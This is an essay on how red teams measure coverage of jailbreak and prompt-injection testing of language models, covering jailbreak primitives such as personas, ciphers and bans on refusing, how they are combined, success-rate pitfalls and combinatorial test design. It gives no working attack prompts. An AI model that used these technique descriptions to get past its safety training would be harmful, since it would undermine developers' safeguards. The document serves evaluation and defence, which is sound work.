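# Decomposing jailbreaks into primitives to measure red-team coverage

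## Jailbreaks, their component techniques and the meaning of coverage

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with building a bomb or writing malware. A request that fails in plain words sometimes succeeds when the user asks the model to answer as a fictional character, writes the request in a cipher or forbids the model to decline. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs".

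A red team, made up of people, programs or both, attacks a system on behalf of its owner or an outside evaluator to find weaknesses. It often needs no statistics, because red teaming often serves as an existence proof, for which one working jailbreak is enough (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*). Statistics start to matter when the team has found little, because that result is only as reassuring as the search was thorough. No team can try every input, since there are around 10^250 possible attack texts of just 50 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026, *SoK*).

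Measuring coverage is an attempt to get around this. Attackers reuse a fairly small stock of techniques, so a team can list them and report what share it has addressed. Whether that share is meaningful depends on what the team counts.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Research on coverage deals with both jailbreaks and prompt injection, a related attack in which attacker text overrides the instructions that a user or an application gave a model. In a typical case, an email assistant reads a message containing a planted instruction to forward the inbox, and follows it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) reports that people often use the two terms interchangeably, but it treats them as successive steps. The injection gets the attacker's text in front of the model, and a jailbreak inside that text can then lift the model's restrictions.

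Damianakis and Psounis, whose taxonomy of injections is called PIAtlas, instead define a jailbreak by its target, the model's own safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, the model's failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. Neither category contains the other. If someone makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor, the attack is only an injection, because it breaks the shop's rules but no safety rule. Coaxing forbidden content out of a model with no application around it is only a jailbreak, because it overrides nobody's instructions.

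*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a test of twelve defences, distinguishes jailbreaks from injections by who attacks whom. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, and in an injection a third party works against the user. These definitions disagree on some cases. A user who extracts an application's confidential instructions commits an injection if the term is defined by mechanism, but not if it requires a third party. A planted email that gets a model to produce bomb-making instructions falls outside NIST's definition of a jailbreak, which requires the attacker to be the system's own user, but the simplest definition, which goes by the content of the output, counts it as both a jailbreak and an injection. Datasets also mix the two. When Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public collections of injections, 20 of the 24 templates from one of them turned out to be jailbreaks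 aimed at safety training.

Evidence on injections is relevant to jailbreaks because attackers build both from largely the same components. Personas, bans on refusing and strings of meaningless characters came out of jailbreak research and also appear in injections. Several of the most detailed recent measurements of coverage concern injections, and their methods of listing and counting techniques should carry over well enough to jailbreaks.

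Success rates and frequencies measured for prompt injections may not carry over to jailbreaks. An injection usually arrives in a web page or a tool's output, which has no authority over the model, so attackers put much of their effort into making it look as if it came from a source with more authority, for example by imitating the formatting of system messages. A jailbreaker already has a user's authority and has to get past safety training, which takes precedence over every channel, so faking higher authority may help less. Damianakis and Psounis also exclude dedicated jailbreak benchmarks from their collection, so their counts don't measure how common a technique is among jailbreaks.

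Scoring also differs. A program can check whether an agent sent an email, but someone has to judge whether a paragraph of chemistry gives real help. *The Attacker Moves Second* uses separate benchmarks for the two kinds of attack and warns that the results are not necessarily comparable across defences.

### From primitive to composite to variant

As a harmless example, suppose a publisher trains a model not to reveal the ending of a detective novel. An attacker who wants the ending knows three techniques: giving the model a persona, encoding the request, and forbidding refusals. Each of these is a primitive, a reusable technique that counts as a single unit. A composite combines two or more primitives, such as a persona and encoding.

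Nobody can send a composite as it stands, because it leaves too much open. The attacker still has to decide who the persona is, which code to use and what the exact words are. Once all of that is fixed, the composite has become a variant, which a team can run and score. (The three terms are those of Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of deployed models by the research organisation FAR.AI.)

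The count depends heavily on the unit chosen. Three primitives make four composites: three pairs and one triple. If the attacker has five personas, four codes and two wordings of the ban, the pairs yield 20 + 10 + 8 = 38 variants and the triple yields another 40. A team that reports "40 attacks tested" might have run every variant of the triple and no pair by itself, or some variants of each composite.

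The order in which primitives are applied also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues write a jailbreak as a transformation τ that turns a base request P into a new prompt P′. τ_persona(τ_code(P)) encodes the request and then wraps a readable persona around it, while τ_code(τ_persona(P)) encodes the persona along with the request. Both attacks contain the same primitives, but it could easily happen that only one of them works on a given model.

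Real attackers often combine techniques. In the jailbreak conversations that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses, role play is the most frequent component of combined attacks, with 331 occurrences. The "Do Anything Now" prompts combine a fictional frame with an attempt to make the model's goals conflict. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen of the jailbreaks use ciphers. Some rely on a single mechanism, while others combine several.

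*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) describes two practical advantages of classifying attacks by component that a list of raw attack strings doesn't offer. Unrecorded combinations show up as empty cells in a table, each a hypothesis to test, and a team can change one component at a time while holding the attacker's aim fixed.

### Attack success rate

The usual score for an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attack achieves its goal. The two shares can differ greatly. Chouldechova and colleagues call the name misleading because published ASRs generally give the share of goals reached, however many attempts each goal took. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01 and K = 392, this probability is 98%.

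The 392 comes from a published comparison that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method, which varied the model's sampling settings, and 31% for a rival that optimises a suffix to the request. The comparison used the best of 392 responses per request for its own method but a single response for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests from another study, with no jailbreak, to the small chat model Llama 2 7B. They drew 50 responses to each at a highly random setting and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The original study had reported 31% with one response each, so an ASR means very little without the number of attempts.

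The judge, the person or program that decides what counts as success, adds an error of its own. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes as successes. With one response per request, the expected score is

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Suppose jailbreaks succeed half the time against each of two models. If a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first model's answers, the measured success rate is 60%. If the same judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second model's answers, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right on 80% of the answers in both cases, and its errors account for the entire apparent difference in safety.

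Even a perfectly measured attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show how the attacker succeeded. Suppose two red teams each make 40 attempts against the same model, with the same 20 forbidden requests and the same list of ten techniques. Team A tries two wordings of a persona on every request. Team B uses each technique four times, trying two different techniques separately on every request.

| Invented example | Team A | Team B |
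|---|---|---|
| Requests broken, of 20 | 14 | 8 |
| ASR by request | 70% | 40% |
| Techniques tried, of 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Techniques with a success, of 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Pairs of techniques tried, of 45 | 0 | 0 |

Team A is much the better attacker by ASR. But a developer who reads only Team A's report will train the model against personas, see Team A's ASR collapse, and release a model that is still vulnerable to six other known techniques, all of which Team B would have found. Team B's four attempts per technique give a poor estimate of how serious each vulnerability is, though, so Team A's report is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the persona problem is serious.

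### Three things called coverage

The last three rows of the table are all "coverage" in ordinary usage, and they answer different questions.

Exercised coverage is the share of listed techniques that a team has tried at least once. It is 10% for Team A and 100% for Team B. It describes only what a team attempted, so one weak attempt at a technique counts as much as a month of work on it.

Successful-technique coverage is the share of listed techniques with which an attacker has succeeded at least once, here 10% and 70%. *ASPIRE* (2026), an automated red-teaming system for AI agents, similarly counts the distinct paths among confirmed vulnerabilities and excludes failed attempts. A path is a combination of a consequence, an injection mechanism and an environment.

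A high figure of this sort shows that the red team is effective and the model is vulnerable. The developer wants its red team to find such weaknesses so that it can repair them. A low figure is harder to interpret. Zero may mean that the model withstood every technique on the list or that the team never tried them, and only the exercised coverage can distinguish the two cases.

Counting a technique as working after "at least one success" also magnifies the judge's errors. Suppose a technique never works, but the judge wrongly marks 2% of failed attempts as successes. After 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The same error rate would raise the technique's measured ASR only from 0 to about 2%, but it can fill a coverage table with techniques that don't work.

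Coverage can also mean the share of combinations that a test has tried. Ten techniques form 45 pairs, and Team B tried none of them, though it tried every technique individually. A full count of combinations also includes settings, such as which persona was used with which code. T-way coverage measures this as the share of all possible combinations of settings for any t factors that appear together in at least one test. If a report doesn't name the unit, "100% coverage" could refer only to single techniques, as it would for Team B.

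### Why an omission flatters the target

A defender has to withstand every technique, while an attacker needs only one. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, state the consequence as an inequality. Let C be the set of all classes of technique and f the target model. Let R_c(f) be the target's survival rate, the share of scenarios in which it holds out against the best attack that uses only class c. If a team tests only the classes in a smaller set S, then

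min over c in S of R_c(f) ≥ min over c in C of R_c(f).

Adding classes of technique to a test set can lower the worst-case resistance rate but never raise it. If a model resists personas in 90% of scenarios, false claims of authority in 80% and encodings in 30%, a team that tests only the first two will report a worst case of 80%, when the true figure is 30%. The reported and true worst cases match only if the tested set S contains a weakest class.

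The inequality does not relate the size of the error to the share of classes left out. A team that tests nine classes out of ten has 90% coverage, but its estimate may be exactly right or off by far more than ten percentage points.

The inequality also assumes the best possible attack within each class, which no real team can guarantee. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which the model Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker, one that revises its attacks in response to the target, in 60% of tool-use scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only faked conversation turns, the survival rate fell to 36%. If the general attacker could also use faked turns, it should have done at least as well as the restricted one, so it evidently did not search those attacks thoroughly enough. A technique can therefore count as exercised even when testing has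 missed most of the damage it can do, which again raises the reported survival rate.

Even the true minimum over all classes overstates the target's robustness. Suppose personas break the first five of ten requests and encodings break the other five. The model resists each class on half the requests, so the minimum is 50%, but an attacker who can switch between the two classes breaks all ten. A prompt that combines a persona with an encoding belongs to neither class alone, and it might break requests that withstand each class separately.

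The value of a coverage figure therefore depends on two questions about evidence, one of which is whether the component techniques are well chosen. If four of Team B's seven successes are ciphers that the model decodes in the same way, the team has found four weaknesses but counted seven. A technique missing from the list also does not lower the team's score on any of the three measures.

The other is whether results from testing the parts, or small combinations of them, predict results for larger combinations. Ten primitives make 1,013 composites, even without counting different choices of persona or code. If the success of a composite follows from how its parts perform separately, a few dozen tests could cover many of them. But if two techniques that fail alone can succeed together, a model could pass all ten single tests and still be jailbroken by a pair.

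## What combinatorial test design guarantees

Software testers have long faced the same problem, because a program may crash only when two settings are combined, such as a particular browser on a particular operating system, and there are too many configurations to test them all. Combinatorial testing guarantees that every small combination of settings, usually every pair, occurs in at least one test. The guarantee is mathematical, but it covers only which combinations the tests include. Passing the tests is reassuring only if failures rarely require more than a few settings at once, and the evidence for that comes from conventional software.

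### Factors, levels and covering arrays

A factor is anything the tester varies, and its levels are the values it can take. A test fixes one level for every factor. A constraint excludes some combinations, for example because a browser doesn't run on an operating system. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases, which make 36 configurations. One constraint rules out two of them. Nine of the remaining 34 are enough to include every permitted pair of levels.

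Those nine tests are a covering array of strength 2. A set of tests is a covering array of strength t if, for any t factors, every permitted combination of their levels appears in at least one test. T-way coverage measures how close any other set of tests comes to this. With k factors of v levels each and no constraints, there are C(k, t) · v^t combinations to cover, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors out of k. Each test contains C(k, t) of these combinations, so a few tests can cover many of them.

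Testers also use a stricter measure, with almost the same name, that counts a group of t factors as covered only when all the combinations of their levels have appeared. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST guide by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), gives an example with four tests of four on-off settings. The tests contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values (79%), but all four combinations of values appear for only two of the six pairs of settings (33%). Qin and colleagues studied 295,624 sets of tests for open-source programs and found that the more lenient measure was a valid predictor of how well a set detects faults.

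### Nine tests for three factors

Suppose a red team varies three things about a forbidden request. The framing is plain, a persona or a fictional story. The encoding is none, a cipher or a translation into another language. The response constraint is none, a ban on refusing or a required format. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 full combinations. There are also 27 pairs of levels, nine for each of the three pairs of factors. Since a test contains three pairs, nine tests can include all 27 only if no pair ever repeats. These nine do it:

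| Test | Framing | Encoding | Response constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | None | None |
| 2 | Plain | Cipher | Ban on refusing |
| 3 | Plain | Translation | Required format |
| 4 | Persona | None | Ban on refusing |
| 5 | Persona | Cipher | Required format |
| 6 | Persona | Translation | None |
| 7 | Fiction | None | Required format |
| 8 | Fiction | Cipher | None |
| 9 | Fiction | Translation | Ban on refusing |

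If the levels of each factor are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the third number in every row is the sum of the other two, minus 3 if the sum reaches 3. Any two levels therefore determine the third, so no pair can occur twice.

No smaller set would work, because framing and encoding alone have nine combinations and each test covers only one of them. By the same reasoning, an array of strength t without constraints needs at least as many tests as the product of the t largest level counts. Generators don't always reach that bound. For a system with two factors of three levels and three factors of two levels, the guide by Kuhn and colleagues gives an array of ten tests, although the bound is nine.

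The guarantee does not extend beyond pairs. The nine tests in the table would miss a jailbreak that works only when a persona, a cipher and a ban on refusing occur together, because the persona and the cipher appear together only in test 5, which has a required format instead of a ban on refusing. The tests contain nine of the 27 possible triples, so if a failure needs one specific triple, and each is equally likely to be the one needed, there is a one-in-three chance that the tests include it.

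None of the six techniques appears alone. Test 1 is the plain request, six tests combine two techniques, and tests 5 and 9 combine three. A team could report 100% pairwise coverage without ever having tried a persona by itself, because "a persona and nothing else" is a combination of three levels, and pairwise coverage guarantees only combinations of two.

The choice of factors matters as much as the choice of tests. Persona and fiction are levels of the same factor here, so no test can combine them, whatever the array's strength. The team could instead make each technique its own factor, present or absent, but the smallest arrays would then combine techniques in strange ways. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives six tests that contain every pair of values for ten on-off factors. One test turns on all ten factors, and each of the others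 turns on four.

The invented Team B had tried none of the 45 pairs of its ten techniques. The all-on test would cover all 45 in a single prompt. That is ideal for a panel of switches, but a prompt that combines ten techniques may be unreadable, and testers would learn almost nothing about any of the pairs from a refusal.

### Building larger arrays, and what random tests miss

For more factors, testers use a generator. *IPOG*, by Lei, Kacker and colleagues, extends an earlier method for pairs to combinations of any size. IPOG is greedy, so it makes the best available choice at each step without revising earlier ones. It starts with every combination of the first t factors and then adds the other factors one at a time. For each new factor, it first extends each existing test with the level that covers the most uncovered combinations. It then adds new tests for any combinations that remain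 uncovered.

A small example in NIST's *Pairwise Testing and Beyond* has two factors, A and B, with two levels each, and a third, C, with three. The generator starts with the four combinations of A and B and adds C1, C2, C3 and C1 to them in order. This leaves four pairs uncovered: A1 with C3, A2 with C2, B1 with C2, and B2 with C3. Two more tests, A2-B1-C2 and A1-B2-C3, cover them. The total of six tests equals the lower bound of 3 × 2.

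Greedy choices can waste tests. In *Improving IPOG’s Vertical Growth Based on a Graph Coloring Scheme*, Kacker, Kuhn and Lei (2015) got smaller arrays for many real systems just by changing the order in which the generator covers the remaining combinations. Serra and colleagues explain that finding the smallest pairwise array becomes NP-hard once constraints forbid some pairs, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

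The size of an array grows roughly in proportion to v^t · log k. Adding factors is therefore cheap and raising t is expensive, since each increase of one in t multiplies the number of tests by about v. The guide by Kuhn and colleagues gives figures for ten factors of four levels, which have 1,048,576 full combinations:

| Ten factors, four levels each | Pairs | Triples | Quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
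| Lower bound on tests | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Tests in the generated array | 30 | 151 | 657 |
| Coverage by equally many random tests | 86% | 90% | 93% |
| Random tests needed for full coverage | 145 | 914 | 2,256 |

With 25 factors instead of ten, the pairwise array grows only from 30 tests to 39.

The coverage of random tests follows from a short calculation. If a group of factors has m equally likely combinations, a random test misses a given one with probability 1 − 1/m. The expected share that N independent tests all miss is

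(1 − 1/m)^N.

In the jailbreak example, each pair of factors has m = 9 combinations, so nine random tests would miss (8/9)^9, or about 35%, of those combinations. For 30 tests of four-level factors, the formula gives (15/16)^30, or 14% missed, which matches the 86% covered in the table.

Random testing is thus a reasonable way to cover most combinations, but the last few take a long time to turn up. In one comparison that Kuhn and colleagues report, a pairwise array even detected slightly fewer failures than the same number of random tests, possibly because the random tests happened to include more combinations of four and five factors. The formula assumes that the tester picks levels uniformly, but people who write jailbreaks favour some levels over others, and any unevenness raises the expected share of combinations they miss.

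### How many factors software failures involve

Pairwise testing was already common when NIST began to ask, in 1999, how many conditions real failures need. The researchers read failure reports and counted the conditions that had to hold together for each failure to occur. The guide by Kuhn and colleagues collects the results, here as the cumulative percentage of failures that up to a given number of factors can trigger:

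| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Mozilla web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Apache web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA scientific database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security software | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance module | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

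The NASA figures come from 329 error reports, which *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed during the system's development. The medical figures come from 109 recalls of software-controlled devices, because the other 233 lacked enough detail. *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) studied the browser and the server. Only the TCAS errors were planted by researchers (Kuhn, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*).

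Most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more, a pattern NIST calls the interaction rule. If no failure involves more than t factors, testing every t-way combination is in effect exhaustive. For high assurance, NIST recommends testing four-way to six-way combinations. Testing only pairs can miss many faults. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite other investigations in which pairwise testing could identify from 50% to 97% of faults. On the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, pairwise testing found over 80% of two classes of planning flaw but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

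These figures cover only failures that somebody had already found and reported, so a fault that needs eight conditions might stay in a program for years without being counted. Slides by SBA Research (2019), a research centre in Vienna, also note that testers and users remove the easy one-factor faults first, so the remaining faults tend to need more factors. The data on this are mixed, since the medical devices were already on the market and still had mostly simple faults. But if developers train their models against each well-known jailbreak technique separately, the remaining weaknesses would probably be more likely to involve combinations.

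A larger doubt is that the suggested explanation for the rule does not apply to language models. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the rule holds because programs contain few complicated decisions. In five airborne systems, 74% of the 7,685 branching conditions depended on a single variable and 94% on at most two. Triggering a fault inside such a branch requires only the conditions that lead to it. A language model's refusals come from learned computations over the whole text, rather than from a hand-written branch that checks for a persona and then for a cipher. The rule might still hold for jailbreaks, but only experiments that measure interactions between techniques can establish that.

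### What changes when the system is a language model

The 2004 paper by Kuhn and colleagues limits its claim to software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events and whose variables take a small set of discrete values. The NIST guide adds that tracing a failure to its cause requires the same input to always produce the same output. Language models meet none of these conditions well.

In a deterministic program, a passed test rules out every combination it contains as the cause of a failure, provided nothing else in the test hides the fault. Testers can therefore narrow down a cause by listing the combinations in failing tests and crossing off any that also occur in a passing one. When a model samples its answers, a single refusal doesn't rule out any combination. An attack that succeeds 2% of the time needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success, because 1 − 0.98^149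 ≈ 0.95. Repeating each of the nine tests above 149 times takes 1,341 runs for a single forbidden request.

Repeating a test helps up to a point. After 149 refusals in a row, the team can say with 95% confidence that the success rate of that exact prompt is below about 2%. This doesn't establish that the combination is safe, and a success rate just under 2% may not deter an attacker who can also send the prompt 149 times. More runs also give an imperfect judge more chances to record a false success.

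Wording is harder to deal with. Testers of ordinary software divide large ranges of values into classes and assume that a program that handles one value in a class correctly will handle the rest. This is often reasonable for a temperature or a file size. But a level called "persona" contains endless possible characters and phrasings, and there is little reason to think a model that resists one will resist them all. An array therefore guarantees coverage of composites, but perhaps with only one variant of each.

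A team can draw several wordings at random for every level, or split a broad level into narrower ones. Splitting adds many tests. With ten factors, going from four levels each to ten raises the pairwise array from 30 tests to 172 and the three-way array from 151 to 2,367. Kuhn and colleagues advise keeping the number of levels below eight or ten where possible, but any realistic list of personas would exceed that limit.

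An ordinary covering array also does not account for the order in which an attacker applies the techniques. Software testers handle order with a sequence covering array, a set of tests in which any t events appear in every possible order. Two tests, one running the whole list forwards and the other backwards, cover every ordering of two events. For ten events, 14 tests cover all 720 ordered triples, compared with 3,628,800 possible orderings of the full list. But each test contains all ten events, so a direct translation into jailbreaks would again put ten techniques into each prompt. It seems more practical to treat order as a separate factor that applies only when a prompt contains at least two techniques whose order can change.

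One part of an attack can also mask another. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate masking with a short program that checks inputs a and b before it checks c and d. If the c-and-d branch contains an error, a test with all four inputs switched on includes the faulty pair but still passes, because the program never reaches that branch.

The nine-test table has the same weakness. Suppose a persona alone can jailbreak the model, but the model cannot read the cipher, misunderstands the translated request and treats an instruction not to refuse as a warning sign. The persona appears only in tests 4, 5 and 6, each of which includes one of these obstacles, so all three attacks fail and the team wrongly concludes that personas don't work.

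Running each of the six techniques alone would catch this, but would take six more tests. Raising the strength to three would also catch it, but with only three factors that means running all 27 combinations. Constraints can remove combinations that make no sense, such as a cipher that the target cannot decode. Some software configurations are physically impossible, but an attacker can send any text, so most exclusions for jailbreaks are judgements about what is worth trying. These judgements need care because each exclusion makes the coverage figure easier to achieve.

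Finally, ordinary users mostly trigger software faults by accident. If pairwise testing finds 97% of the faults in a medical device, the remaining 3% appear only in unusual circumstances, and a manufacturer might reasonably accept the risk. An attacker looks for those circumstances and shares them once found. Raising t leaves fewer untested combinations that could cause such failures, but it does not help much against an adaptive attacker, who keeps the same techniques and changes the wording until something works.

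NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* states that even high-strength testing does not guarantee finding all defects. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes measuring the remaining risk by the share of untested combinations, since nobody has shown that the program handles those combinations correctly. For a language model, that share is at best a minimum estimate of the risk, because random outcomes and untried wordings leave doubt about the tested combinations as well.

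### ASTRAL: a full grid of prompts

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach directly to chat models. It has three factors: 14 categories of harm, six writing styles (such as slang, misspellings and role-play), and five persuasion techniques (such as citing an expert). One language model writes a prompt for a chosen combination, the target answers, and another model judges whether the answer is unsafe.

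The tool can select combinations by pairwise or higher-strength coverage. A pairwise array would need at least 14 × 6 = 84 tests. In the experiment, Ugarte and colleagues instead ran all 420 combinations with three prompts each, or 1,260 prompts per target. Across seven models from OpenAI, Meta and others, the best version of the tool produced 1,126 answers that the judge classified as unsafe, about 13% of the total. For most of the models, at least two of the three versions produced more than twice as many unsafe answers as an equally large sample from an existing dataset. Role-play was the most effective style overall, followed by technical language, though neither was very effective against the two Llama models. The persuasion techniques differed little in effectiveness.

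The comparison does not show that the grid helped, because all three versions of the tool used the same grid, and the tool's prompt writer had access to examples that had already worked on GPT-3.5. An experiment on coverage would have kept the prompt writer fixed and compared the grid with random or pairwise selection.

Full three-way coverage also leaves much untested here. The target answered each prompt once, so each combination had three chances to reveal a weakness. If a combination produces unsafe answers 2% of the time, three attempts have only about a 6% chance of producing one. The published results count failures separately for each style, technique and category, so they don't show which pairs or triples failed more often than their individual components.

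The procedure does not check that a prompt has the requested features or asks for anything harmful. One sample prompt for the question style asks how communities can prevent cruelty to animals. Because styles are levels of a single factor, the grid never combines role-play with slang. Ugarte and colleagues also leave out adversarial jailbreaks because they want to imitate users without technical skill. The list therefore omits ciphers and bans on refusing, and full coverage of the grid does not test them.

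### TestifAI: predicting combinations instead of running them

A covering array relies on failures showing up in small combinations of factors. The framework in *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) instead allows failures to involve many factors, as long as the results of small combinations predict those of larger ones.

The experiments measure how often five classifiers, four for images and one for text, still give the right label after harmless changes to their input, such as blur and brightness for images or typos and synonyms for text. Each change has six levels of severity, from 0 (absent) to 5, so three changes give 216 configurations: one with no change, 15 with a single change, 75 with two and 125 with all three. If the order of the changes mattered, there would be 916.

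If changes act independently, multiplying a classifier's accuracies under each change predicts its accuracy under all of them. A classifier that is right 90% of the time under one change, 80% under another and 70% under a third should be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three. But changes often interact, so Arif and colleagues run all 91 configurations with at most two changes and train a random forest, a statistical model made of many decision trees, on the outcomes. The forest then predicts the outcomes of the other 125 configurations.

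For broad regions of the test space, the average error was below 7%. In the hardest region, where all three changes were at severity 3 or above and the forest had no training examples, its estimates of average accuracy were off by at most 11 percentage points. With four changes there are 1,296 configurations, and training on only the 171 that involve at most two changes gave similarly accurate estimates. Training on these small combinations also worked better than training on the same number of configurations drawn at random from the whole space.

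This is good evidence that tests of paired changes can predict the effect of three changes together when each change gradually lowers a classifier's accuracy. It applies less well to jailbreaks, because personas and ciphers have no natural scale of severity, and Arif and colleagues exclude attacks that cannot be divided into meaningful levels. They also warn that the method can fail when three changes interact in a way that single and paired tests do not reveal, and suggest running a modest number of three-way tests where testers suspect such an interaction.

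Averages are also less useful for security. An error of a few percentage points hardly matters when accuracy drops from 90% to 50%, but it hides the difference between an attack that never works and one that works 2% of the time. The method fails completely when a red team would need it most, which is when a model has refused every technique on its own and every pair. All the training examples then have the same outcome, so the forest will predict a refusal for every triple, including any that would succeed.

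## How attack taxonomies divide jailbreaks into parts

Combinatorial testing starts from a list of factors and levels, which a software tester can often read off a settings menu. Language models have no built-in list of jailbreak techniques, so a red team takes one from a taxonomy or writes its own. There are dozens of taxonomies, and they differ in what they count as one technique. Network security teams faced the same problem earlier with a much more settled catalogue, and their coverage scores were still less informative than many buyers thought.

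### Tactics, techniques and procedures

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of how real intruders behave in computer networks. In ATT&CK, a tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage, such as avoiding detection. A technique is a general way of achieving it, such as deleting the traces of an intrusion, and a procedure is a specific implementation of the technique, such as clearing the event log with a particular Windows utility. In jailbreak terms, a technique is roughly a primitive and a procedure is closer to a variant.

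MITRE also maintains CAPEC, a catalogue of attack patterns against software that nests specific patterns under more general ones. For example, SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input field, is a kind of command injection and has narrower kinds of its own. Someone who reports testing 20 CAPEC patterns therefore has to say how specific those patterns are.

ATT&CK usually appears as a matrix with a column for each tactic and a cell for each technique. Defenders can colour in the cells for which they have a detection method to see the gaps, and can easily turn the result into a score. Every year since 2018, MITRE has re-enacted the attack chains of known groups against security products and published the results by technique, as *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) describes. In a 2020 survey, 57% of security professionals said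 they used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked. Consultants began auditing their clients' coverage, and vendors began advertising the coverage of their products.

### What coverage of ATT&CK was worth

The best evidence on these scores comes from Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* They studied products that watch a company's computers for signs of an attack. These products rely largely on rules, which are search queries that analysts write and tag with one or more ATT&CK techniques. The main sample, from October 2022, has 867 rules from Carbon Black, 911 from Splunk and 473 from Elastic. The version of ATT&CK in use had 14 tactics and 191 techniques.

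The three products covered 55%, 52% and 48% of the techniques. Many of these techniques were covered only by rules that the vendors rated as low or medium risk, which analysts are less likely to act on. Counting only high-risk rules reduced coverage to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black publishes no risk scores. In each product, 10% to 13% of techniques had a single rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique.

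Fifty-three of the techniques were not covered by any product. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these and found a likely reason why 51 of them were missed. For 21, the suggested detection methods don't work well, often because they would raise too many false alarms. Others happen outside what the product monitors, for example when an attacker studies the victim's social media. A vendor that aimed for 100% coverage would have to add bad rules, so a product with a higher score could easily be worse.

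Inconsistent labels were a bigger problem. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as a piece of malware or a known vulnerability, that rules in at least two products named explicitly. The labels matched completely for only one of the 37, and for 19 of them no two products shared a technique label. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the same malware does many things and two vendors may look for different ones. But labels also differed when the rules looked for the same behaviour. Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of a network lookup tool, but Elastic's label implied that the attacker was trying to control the machine, while Splunk's implied that the attacker was stealing data from it.

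MITRE warns users not to treat the ATT&CK matrix as a checklist to complete, or to assume that a defence that catches one form of a technique will catch the others. Its staff also told the researchers that ATT&CK lists only behaviour that people have repeatedly verified, so it may lack new attacks. The warnings have had limited effect. Staff at a company that assesses cyber risk said its customers read 90% coverage as "90% secure".

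A red team is in a somewhat better position than these vendors because it marks a cell as covered after running an attack, rather than after writing a rule that may never fire. But two teams may still label the same attack differently.

### Four ways of dividing attacks on language models

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed an early division by cause in 2023, arguing that jailbreaks exploit two failures of safety training. In the first, competing objectives, the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse, for example when a user dictates how the answer must begin. In the second, mismatched generalisation, the model has learned to read something its safety training didn't cover, such as a cipher. This division explains well why many jailbreaks work, but it makes a poor checklist because two tests would be enough to cover both categories, and a tester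 cannot always tell from a prompt which failure it exploits. Their own test set included attacks that combined a dictated opening with an encoded request.

A second approach is to collect techniques as people use them. The organisers of HackAPrompt, a public competition in tricking language models, published a list of 29 in 2023, drawn from the literature and the competition. The list is much more concrete, but Damianakis and Psounis point out that it has no class for social engineering and is not a strict partition. Its entries can be kinds or parts of other entries. "Context switching", for instance, is the parent of "context continuation" and "context termination". A team that counts all 29 separately would get credit twice for some attacks.

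MLCommons (2026), a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, instead starts from a taxonomy of mechanisms, because it considers ad hoc jailbreak tests hard to defend. Its scheme sorts single-message attacks into four families: small perturbations of the text, abuse of encodings, overt carriers such as personas and direct overrides, and attacks that depend on composition and order. Each attack gets one category, which makes totals easy to add up but obscures the parts of a composite attack. For example, prompts that join a persona to an override have their own category. A tester who fills it has also tried both components, but the score doesn't reflect this. The scheme also separates some altered wordings by how the attacker produced them, so the same sentence could belong in different categories depending on whether a person wrote it or carried it over from an attack on another model.

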